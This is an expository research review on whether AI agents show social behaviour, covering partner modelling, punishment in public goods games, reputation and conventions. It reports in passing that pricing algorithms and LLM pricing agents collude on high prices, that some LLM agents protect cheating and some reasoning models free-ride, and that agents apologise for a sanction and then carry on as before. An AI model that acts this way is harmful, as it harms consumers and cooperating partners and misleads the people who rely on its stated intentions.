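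Testing an agent with partners from other training seeds is a poor substitute for testing it with partners that follow different rules. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and can score up to 25, agents trained by one standard method scored 24.4 with partners from other seeds, but 4.4 with a bot that follows human players' conventions for hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with the same bot, and 20.3 after the model received a written description of the conventions, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. An agent that fails a partner swap may lack a model of its partner or may just not know the partner's rules, and giving it the rules helps to show which.

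### Two-thirds of the average

Predicting others is harder when they are making predictions too. Economists who study how people play games describe this with *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player does not model the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

In the standard example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore says 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In general, level *k* says

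50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*.

This approaches zero, which is the equilibrium: if everyone says zero, nobody can do better by changing.

An agent that reasons at a higher level does not necessarily model others better. In a 1995 experiment, people's guesses averaged about 36.7, so the winning number, two-thirds of the average, was about 24.5. A level-2 player would have come close, but a level-10 player would have guessed 0.9 and lost, because it would have greatly overestimated how far the others reason.

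In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used this game and another to test Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Teo also varied how random the models' output was, how compressed the models were, whether they had been trained to follow instructions, and how the prompt described the game. Teo concludes that each model's training ties its level to the type of game, and that the model does not adjust this level during play.

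In the guessing game, most models' guesses clustered at one or two numbers, whereas people's were spread out. Larger models generally guessed lower, as they should if they reason more deeply, but only after Teo excluded two of the six models. The other four were in the predicted order at most settings. At any one setting, this would happen by chance one time in 24.

The two exceptions show that a guess is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it. The model with 3 billion weights guessed about 0.9 in its most compressed form, which would make it almost a level-10 player. With less compression it guessed 44.5, so Teo attributes the low number to the compression. The largest model always guessed 44.44. That is shallower than level 1 for a player who starts from 50, but it also equals 100 × (2/3)² to two decimal places, which is what a player would guess after starting from the highest possible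 number and taking two steps.

The guessing game had only one round, so it can't show whether a model's level changes with experience. The evidence for that comes from the second game, where four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size.

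In a separate intervention test, Teo told an agent how much the others would contribute and asked for its own contribution. The larger models passed. For every extra token from the others, the largest model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, about as much as people who match their contributions to the group's. The model with 1.5 billion weights added 0.12 to 0.23.

I think these results are evidence that the agents' choices depend on other players, but not of any particular level of level-k reasoning. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it puts in the pot, so one that cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing at level 1 or above. A player that gives more when the others do is reciprocating, which level-k reasoning does not predict.

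The flat contributions are also weaker evidence of a fixed level than they seem. Each group consisted of copies of the same model with the same settings. If the others keep contributing, even an agent that updates its expectations after every round has no reason to contribute less. A better test would place one model among scripted partners whose contributions fall.

Teo's result on the end of the game is harder to dismiss. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing as before at all but one setting, whereas people usually cut back at least partly. The model did respond to the type of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so the failure to cut back may be limited to small models from one family.

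### Every history an opponent could produce

A few rounds of play show how an agent responds to only a few histories. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested strategies against every possible history. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words, either selfish or for the good of the group, and then to turn it into a program. This produced 9,216 programs for three games. In each round, a player cooperates or defects and learns only how many of the others cooperated.

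With three opponents, that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Before the first round of a seven-round game there is one possible history, before the second there are 4, before the third 16, and so on:

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,461.

Willis and colleagues ran each program 30 times on every history, since some programs make random choices, and recorded how often it cooperated. The resulting list of 5,461 numbers is the program's *behavioural fingerprint*. Averaging the numbers would hide most of the information in them, as three strategies from the comparison set show. The table gives each strategy's chance of cooperating after the first round.

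| Strategy | 0 others cooperated last round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if at least two others did | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate if fewer than two others did | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Over all possible histories, each of the three players cooperates half the time. The random player ignores other players, while the remaining two respond to them in opposite ways.

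The programs that the models wrote varied most in, roughly, how much they cooperated (61% of the variation), and next in whether they cooperated after the other players had cooperated or after the other players had defected (9%). In a game much like Teo's, the group-minded programs from Claude and GPT were closest to a strategy that cooperates if at least one other player did. Gemini's were closest to one that cooperates only if all three did.

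A fingerprint is an intervention test carried out on every possible record of the opponents' actions, so a program whose entries never change with that record doesn't depend on those actions. It can't show whether a program that does respond represents what the opponents want. The programs themselves are more informative on this point. Willis and colleagues print six typical ones for the shared-pot game, and all six apply fixed rules to past numbers. One from Claude always cooperates if at least half of the others did so in the previous round, and cooperates with a lower probability if fewer did. A selfish one from GPT waits for two good rounds with no decline between them. None of the six forecasts the opponents' next move or represents their aims.

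In the game with a shared resource such as a forest, many programs seemed to respond mainly to how much of the resource was left, not to what the other players were doing. Because the other players' harvesting reduces the resource, such a program will seem to respond to them. To tell whether a program responds to the players or only to the resource, an experimenter would have to change the resource without changing the players' behaviour, perhaps by adding a fire that destroys half the forest.

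The selfish programs from all three models almost always defected in the last round, unlike Teo's largest Qwen model. Planning a whole strategy in advance may make it easier to account for the end of the game than deciding round by round, though the models also differed.

### Asking the model what others believe

Theory-of-mind tests take a more direct approach by giving a language model a short story and asking about the people in it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit questions, about what somebody knows or believes, from applied questions, about what that person will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. An explicit question is whether she knows the milk is sour, and an applied question is whether she will pay for it or put it back.

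On a test of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%, and the model's errors must have been systematic. Perhaps it predicted that people would act on the facts in the story, like the robot that waits wherever the screws are.

Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised the figure for behaviour to 63.2%. The model had the information it needed but often failed to use it until the prompt mentioned it. The gap between explicit and applied questions was large in all three models that Saxena and colleagues tested on this benchmark. On another benchmark the gap nearly vanished, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. All three models were small, with at most about 20 billion weights.

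Asking an agent to predict what a shopper will do only tests whether it can answer a question. *EnactToM* reports that several models did substantially better on questions about beliefs than on tasks that required them to use those beliefs to decide what to do. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes agents based on GPT-4o-mini that were told other people's beliefs explicitly and still did not act accordingly.

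These models are far from the strongest available, and the newer programs in Overcooked show that agents from better models can act on what their partners seem to understand. But a gap between knowing and applying remains. When Chirra and colleagues asked four recent models about the Hanabi conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules and 42% to 75% for applying them to a particular hand. The questions concern rules rather than beliefs, but the results are another reason to treat a correct answer as weak evidence of what an agent will do.

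Conversely, GPT-6 Astra scored zero when Chirra and colleagues asked it to explain the coordination problems in Overcooked V2, yet it wrote programs that solved them. The questions included the benchmark's name but no description of the kitchens, so the model may have been unable to identify what they referred to.

### Three ways to correct a misunderstanding

An agent that works well with unfamiliar partners could be modelling them or following a good heuristic. This difference is easier to study in programs written by language models, because researchers can read the code. Chirra and colleagues describe three senders for an Overcooked V2 kitchen in which the sender sees the recipe and places markers on counters, and a cook has to work out what the markers mean.

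The *modeller*, from GPT-6 Astra, keeps a list of ways the cook might read the markers, with a probability for each. When the cook starts a dish, the program multiplies a reading's probability by 0.98 if it predicted that dish and by 0.02 if it predicted the other. If there were only two readings, equally likely at first, a single dish would raise the one that predicted it from 50% to 98%. The program then places the markers that are most likely to make this cook prepare the right dish.

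The *record-keeper*, from another run of GPT-6 Astra, notes which ingredient the cook used after each signal. It reuses signals that worked and tries new ones when the cook does nothing.

The *switcher*, from Claude Fable 5.1, has three ways of asking for one recipe and one way of asking for the other. If the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts with the wrong ingredient, the switcher moves to the next of the three ways. It can do this up to four times in a game.

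All three change their signals when the cook misunderstands, so an experimenter who checks only for a change will not tell them apart. A scripted cook that reads every signal the wrong way round would help to distinguish them. The switcher could never successfully ask for the second recipe, since it has only one signal for it. The record-keeper would have to try each signal to learn what it does. If the reversed reading was on its list, the modeller could choose the right signal without ever having used it, because each reading covers all the signals. Correct behaviour in cases that an agent has not met is therefore the best sign of a model. The record-keeper also has a crude model, since it uses its notes to predict the cook's response and choose a signal, whereas the switcher makes no predictions.

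Some of the programs also anticipate what a partner will do next. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs assumes that a partner carrying an ingredient will put it in the pot, and leaves that ingredient off its own list. It drops this assumption after 20 steps without a new sighting. In Hanabi, one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs predicts which card its partner would discard after each possible hint, and favours hints that save an important card. This comes close to Castelfranchi's strong social action, because the program chooses its hint to change what its partner does. Chirra and colleagues selected these excerpts to illustrate what the programs can do, so the excerpts don't show how common such modelling is.

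In these games, both players always have the same goal, so a program can do well by working out what its partner understands or is about to do, without taking its partner's goal into account. Testing whether an agent responds to its partner's goal requires a partner whose goal can change while its past behaviour stays the same, such as the larger robot when it is given a new order. The agent must also be able to learn of the change before the partner's next move, for example by overhearing an instruction.

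## Does punishing others show that an agent is social?

The third Fraunhofer indicator is taking part in sanctioning others or updating their reputations. Counting punishments is not enough to show that agents share a rule, even though punishment looks like the best evidence of one because it seems to require that somebody broke a rule. The count would also include harm that agents do to each other to get at the same food, to win back customers, or for no known reason.

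### Who pays for enforcement?

Experimenters often study punishment in a *public goods game*, like the shared-pot game that Teo gave to Qwen models. If each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and contributes *c* of them, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by *α* before sharing it out, a player finishes the round with

*e* − *c* + *α* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*.

If seven players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, each player finishes with 32 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 20 when nobody contributes. But a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player that gave it. A *free rider* that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute everything finishes with 47.4, and the others finish with 27.4 each.

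Now suppose the players can fine each other after seeing the contributions, and that paying 1 token takes 3 from the target. The free rider gained 15.4 tokens by not contributing. If each of the six contributors pays 1 token to fine the free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if they had contributed. If the free rider contributes in the next round, each of the other six gains 4.6 tokens.

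Each contributor would do even better if somebody else paid its share of the fines, because it would gain the same 4.6 tokens without spending one. Punishment is therefore itself a public good that players can free-ride on, which is called the *second-order problem*. In the last round, a player that cares only about its own tokens has no reason to punish anyone.

One solution is a *metanorm*, a rule that players should also punish those who fail to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents developed metanorms. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly all of them cheated, and they protected cheating by punishing the few agents that punished it. Horiguchi and colleagues think the cheaters saw punishment of cheating as a disturbance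 of order.

### When does a punishment uphold a rule?

A punishment that upholds a rule should have five features, and an experimenter can test each of them:

- It falls on rule-breakers. In the public goods game, players that contribute little should draw more fines than players that contribute a lot.
- It depends on the breach. If the experimenter changes only what the target did, the punishment should stop. A robot that shoves others away from a charger whether or not they jumped the queue probably just wants the charger.
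- It costs the punisher something that it does not get back.
- Agents that the breach did not harm punish it too.
- It changes with the rule. If a group of robots switches from keeping left to keeping right, its members should start punishing those that still keep left.

Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sanction does not require the punisher to lose anything, and a reminder that takes nothing from the punisher can uphold a rule. A loss is still useful evidence, because an agent that loses by punishing was not doing it for immediate profit. Similarly, punishment by a third party rules out revenge. *Outraged AI* (2025) tests for third-party punishment with a 60-trial game in which people or language models watch one simulated player divide money with another and can then punish unfairness that did not affect them.

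A third party might still punish to look trustworthy. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes an experiment with a public and a private condition to separate this motive from others. A language-model agent watches someone with $10 decide whether to share it, and can pay to punish that person. In the public condition, the agent knows that its next partner will learn what it did. If it punishes less in private, some of its public punishment was meant to make it look trustworthy.

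Only the last of the five features bears directly on whether the rule is shared. An agent with a built-in dislike of low contributors could have the first four and still punish them in a group that had agreed to contribute nothing. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, even a pointless one, so a punisher that follows its group should be able to enforce very different rules.

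### Price wars

Programs that only pursue private profit can learn to punish. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without exchanging messages. For scale, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives a competitive price of 1.47 in one standard market with two sellers, and a price of 1.93 if a monopolist owned both.

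The threat of punishment kept prices high. When one seller cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices.

Sellers can punish price cuts, and learn to avoid making them, out of self-interest and without following a rule. Suppose two sellers earn 10 euros a day each when both charge a high price and 6 each when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. A seller that cuts its price and sets off a two-day price war earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 euros over three days. It would have earned 30 by leaving its price alone, so it learns not to cut. The other seller also has a selfish reason to fight, because on the second day it earns 6 if it matches the low price and 2 if it doesn't.

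These price wars follow a breach and harm the seller responsible, but they lack other features of rule enforcement. The punisher gives up nothing by cutting its price instead of keeping it high. In a market with three sellers, the war also hurts the one that never cut its price. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues studied a market in which sellers cannot be sure why prices have dropped, and found that the algorithms also started price wars after a fall in demand, even without a breach.

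Anagnou and Salge take a different view, because they define norms by what a group does, regardless of what goes on inside its members. They ask whether the agents' behaviour converges, whether the pattern depends on the agents' power to reward or punish each other, and whether similar groups can settle on different patterns. The pricing algorithms do well on all three criteria. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at a range of prices, depending on the history of each run.

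Anagnou and Salge contrast this with the race for speed among trading firms. A new cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm invests because the others do, but the race always moves towards the fastest speed that technology allows. No firm can punish another for being fast, so a slower pace never becomes the custom.

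Anagnou and Salge make a good case that a price has something in common with a norm if it could have been different and sellers defend it. But their definition applies to the group, whereas the Fraunhofer definition concerns what a single agent's policy depends on. A Q-learning seller can help defend such a price by storing which price earned the most after each combination of previous prices, without representing its rival's intentions or expecting the rival to share a rule.

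Language models complicate this question because they can produce written reasoning about price wars as well as start them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues (2026) examined whether such agents reason about the risk of a price war and whether they respond to competitors' past prices in a way consistent with a strategy of reward and punishment. Doing both would show that the agents depend on each other, but an agent seeking only profit would behave in the same way.

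Profit also explains when the threats should fail. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that a seller with worse market data than its rival cannot reliably detect price cuts and so cannot credibly threaten to punish them. High prices then last only if the sellers care more about future profits than equally informed sellers would need to. To test whether a seller also cares about a rule, an experimenter could let it pay to fine a price-cutter in a market where it sells nothing. The Q-learning sellers would have no reason to pay, because the fine would not increase their profits.

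### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built an agent that learns which behaviour its group punishes and then helps to punish it. They tested groups of these agents in two simulated worlds, one adapted from the berry field of Köster and colleagues, where berries grow fastest when the field is all one colour. In this version, half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green and none prefer blue. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats one, so the others can see who has planted what and who has only eaten.

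Agents can also zap each other at short range. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target's score and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

Each agent receives a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another. The record contains what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. From this, the agent trains a *classifier*, a network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish what the agent now sees. The agent then earns a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

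- +*α* if it zaps another agent when Ψ is at least 0.5,
- −*β* if it zaps another agent when Ψ is below 0.5,
- 0 if it doesn't zap.

In the main experiments, *β* was twice *α*, so an agent lost more reward by punishing against the group's judgement than it gained by punishing in line with it. The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no verdict as an input.

Early in training, the agents zap more or less at random, and by chance some colours get zapped more than others. The classifiers learn this slight pattern, the bonus leads agents to repeat it, and agents of the unpopular colours learn to change what they plant. Over 20 training runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the berry patches on average. The agents also earned more than agents without the classifier and the bonus, even after subtracting their losses from being zapped.

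The second world had apples to eat and two kinds of pollution to clean. Apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind rather than both equally. In ten runs, agents with the classifier were again better at choosing a common task and earned more.

Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as agents without it in the berry field and more often in the cleaning game, so they did better because they used zaps differently. Agents without the classifier zapped each other partly to get rid of competitors for food. Agents with it were more likely to zap another agent for eating without planting, or for planting the wrong colour, than for planting the dominant one. Counting punishments in the berry field would therefore not have distinguished the two groups, though only one used punishment to support a common project.

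The rule a group adopts is partly arbitrary. If many agents happen to plant blue early on, the group can settle on blue and punish agents that plant their own preferred colours instead. This is good evidence that the agents were enforcing the group's rule rather than a fixed idea of what deserves punishment.

The experiment is weaker evidence of costly enforcement, because the designers solved the second-order problem by rewarding the agents for punishing. The bonus depends on the group's rule, like the *w* points that the sixth robot in the corridor gained, but these agents gain points for enforcing the rule, not for following it. The classifier comes fairly close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, although it predicts what other agents will do, not what they think one ought to do. An experimenter could test how much the policy relies on the classifier by reversing its output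 without changing the berries or the other agents.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in the cleaning game, the agents' earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that once a group has stamped out a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as forbidden. Another possibility is that the classifier learned from stray zaps at agents that were doing the right thing. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but a frozen classifier cannot adapt if the group's rule changes later. In another variation, agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without the classifier, but not as well as agents with the public record.

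Milder sanctions can work too. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a pandemic with 100 agents, in which healthy agents could force infected ones into quarantine, warn them, or merely hint at disapproval by acting coldly towards them. Groups that used hints reached the norm of staying at home faster and needed fewer penalties. However, the designers supplied the prohibition at the start, so the experiment is about how compliance with a known rule spreads. They also counted a warning as half of a real penalty and a hint as 30% of one, which is the sort of conversion Leibo and colleagues want to avoid.

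### Rewards, punishments and reasoning models

The language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) were not paid for punishing others. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of the public goods game described above, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a *sanctioning institution* or a *sanction-free institution*, each with its own pot. After contributing, only members of the sanctioning institution could reward or punish each other.

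Each member of the first institution received another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions or keep. For each token spent, an agent could reward another agent with 1 token or punish it by taking 3. If nobody punished anyone, an agent finished the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed. The prompts contained the rules but no goal. Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent could not retaliate against a particular opponent in later rounds.

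The design comes from an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), and the first row shows the results of that experiment. The human figure for choosing the sanctioning institution is from the final rounds. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Tokens per round |
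|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | close to 0% at the end | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
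| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are *reasoning models*, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less than the four ordinary models. One of o1-mini's explanations was that the sanction-free institution could not enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would maximise the model's own payoff. Llama's explanation was instead that a large contribution would increase the pot and might influence how others rewarded Llama.

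The word "free-riders" in the paper's subtitle fits o1-mini and o1-preview better than the other models. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini mostly stuck to about 10 tokens whatever happened. With high reasoning, it switched between cooperating and giving little. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

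People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. This preference does not count against the models, since rewards are also sanctions that convey approval. Rewarding also saves tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. The agents in the high-reasoning run contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned them about 47.5 each if nobody had punished. They earned 37.0, less than if they had all done nothing. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but earned more, apparently because it punished hardly anyone.

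Joining the sanctioning institution is poor evidence that an agent is willing to enforce rules. GPT-4o nearly always joined, perhaps for the rewards or because the threat of punishment might be enough to make others contribute. The ratio of punishments to rewards also does not show whether the agents punished low contributors.

### Fines for the generous

Teo did record whom the agents punished. In a second version of the shared-pot game, each of the four players saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to 10 points to each of them. As in the earlier examples, each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the player punished. When people had this option, their final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens out of 20, but those of the Qwen models fell slightly at every model size.

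| Model size (billions of weights) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token the target contributed | The same, first round only | Correlation between punishment received and given next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
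| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

A positive number in the fourth column means that generous players drew more punishment. The model with 1.5 billion weights gave, on average, about six more punishment points to a player that contributed 10 tokens more than another. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish low contributors. People sometimes punish high contributors too, more in some societies than in others. One explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on those who punished them.

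Teo rules out revenge as an explanation for the models' behaviour, partly because the punishment an agent received had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next round. Teo adds that the models with the strongest bias against generous players already showed it in the first round, when no agent yet had anything to avenge. This is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, but the model with 7 billion weights at first punished low contributors more and only later turned against generous players.

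The prompts make the near-zero correlation less informative. According to Teo, an appendix reproduces every prompt the agents received. The prompt for assigning punishment lists only the current round's contributions, so an agent reading it would not know whether anyone had punished it before. The printed prompts for deciding how much to contribute do not mention punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they could neither take revenge nor be deterred unless they noticed that their earnings were lower than expected. Punishment may then have failed to raise contributions more because of the prompts than because of the models. This objection does not apply to the bias against generous players, since agents could see the contributions when they punished.

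Teo also called the same sanction a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". A punishment expresses disapproval, whereas a fee is a price for doing something, so an agent that cares about its group's approval might respond differently to the two even if it loses the same number of tokens. Teo found that harsher words did not consistently raise or lower contributions, and concludes that the economic cost of the sanctions explains the fall in cooperation.

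But the names did matter in some cases. The model with 14 billion weights contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the sanction was called a "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points". That gap is more than twice as large as the effect of introducing sanctions. Teo also reports that the models' choice of targets changed substantially with the wording. The wording therefore affected these models, but the effects did not match how much disapproval the words express. Some of the variation may be noise, and the program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number.

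These punishments clearly have only one of the five features, a cost to the punisher, who gave up a token for each point. They were mostly aimed at the wrong players, and Teo did not test whether they would change with the group's rule. Costly punishment with no visible benefit to the punisher looks more like a mistake here than a sign of devotion to a rule, though it can be such a sign in other cases.

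### Acting on a reputation

An agent can also sanction another by refusing to help it. Researchers study this in the *donation game*, also called the donor game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, everyone gains if agents make a habit of helping. But a donor and recipient never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the donor, and a selfish donor will help only if others will hear about it.

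One simple form of reputation is the *image score*, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that a rule of helping only agents with good scores can keep out agents that never help only if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With the numbers above, donors have to know the score more than a third of the time.

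The second-order problem returns when some agents help everybody, whatever the recipient's score. As long as nobody refuses help, these agents earn exactly as much as agents that check scores, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. Once they are common enough, an agent that never helps can exploit them. Image scores make this worse, because a donor loses points for refusing to help such an agent. More elaborate reputation rules therefore allow *justified punishment*, in which a donor keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a recipient with a bad one.

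Refusing to help also differs from paying to fine someone, because the donor keeps what it would have given. An agent that refuses to help a miser may be enforcing a rule or may just be ungenerous. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes a donor's strategy by two probabilities, that of helping a recipient with a good reputation and that of helping one with a bad reputation. An agent that always helps is (1, 1), one that never helps is (0, 0), and one that helps only recipients with a good reputation is (1, 0). The difference between the two probabilities measures how much the agent acts on reputation, if the experimenter changes nothing else about the recipient.

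Some experiments only ask models to judge actions. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read descriptions of what a player had done, and to whom, and labelled each action good or bad. They did this 50 times for every combination of action and reputations. The labels show what the models approve of when asked, but not whether a model would give up anything to help a player it had called good.

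In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents played a donation game in which only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient could then post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The agents were prompted to pursue their own long-term interest.

Without gossip, none of the four reasoning models ever helped, so every agent had the lowest possible image score. With gossip, they helped between 69% and 100% of the time. Ordinary chat models also helped more with gossip. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from 36% to 99%. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never posted anything, the others judged it badly and also helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated.

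They may have done so for selfish reasons. A donor that gives up 1 token now and has a good reputation will receive 3 when it is next a recipient. If *γ* is how much it values a token in the next round compared with one now, helping is worthwhile when 3*γ* ≥ 1, or more generally when *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. The reasoning models generally helped less when *γ* was low. They also mostly refused to help in games with a known last round, as selfish agents would, although some chat models kept helping in those games.

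Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, rather than inherently less cooperative as *Corrupted by Reasoning* might suggest. The two studies used different models, and Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell their agents to be selfish, so the results may not conflict. In both studies, however, a reasoning model's cooperation is weak evidence that it values the rule, because the cooperation may disappear when the incentive does.

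Gossip requires a more basic shared rule, since agents have to agree on what a message means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. The agents didn't need this explanation for messages in words, because the models had already learned what praise and criticism mean. Agents could also check gossip against their own experience. When two agents never helped others but praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the liars.

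Vallinder and Hughes let agents make their own rules about reputation. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds, in which the recipient got two units for every unit a donor gave up. Donors saw how the recipient had treated others. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations. According to Anagnou and Salge, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed.

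Over the generations, the Claude agents began to consider how a recipient's past partners had treated others, as well as whether the recipient had been generous. An agent needs this information to tell a stingy recipient from one that had refused to give to a stingy agent. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and earned somewhat more, whereas the Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

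But the prompt told all the agents to maximise their units, and only those with the most units survived. Vallinder and Hughes therefore show that some models can build and use a system of reputations when this earns them more units, but not whether they would maintain one otherwise. Anagnou and Salge propose experiments in which the prompt sets no explicit goal, so anything the agents treat as worth protecting would come from their training.

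They also warn that language-model agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, then carry on as before. If a harsher sanction produces only a longer apology, it has not affected anything the agent acts to protect. The same caution applies to agents that hand out sanctions, including those that post disapproving replies on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that calls another untrustworthy and then pays it in advance has reported a reputation without acting on it.

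## Did the agents form a convention, or did they agree from the start?

The fourth Fraunhofer indicator is convergence on shared symbols or protocols. In one version of the donation game, for example, agents gossip by sending only a 0 or a 1, so they have to agree on which number means "good", and either would work. But copies of a single language model may agree from the start, in which case they haven't converged. If every copy would choose 1 for "good" without meeting another agent, their agreement is not evidence that any of them depends on the others.

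### Several equally good solutions

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one good way to do it. The two robots in the corridor have such a problem, since they can both keep left or both keep right. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it on condition that they do. There must also be an alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it.

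An agent that meets these conditions also seems to meet the Fraunhofer definition, because it follows a shared rule and expects something of other agents. Leibo and colleagues require only precedent, so an agent that copies what it has seen could qualify without expecting anything of other agents.

### How a group settles on a word

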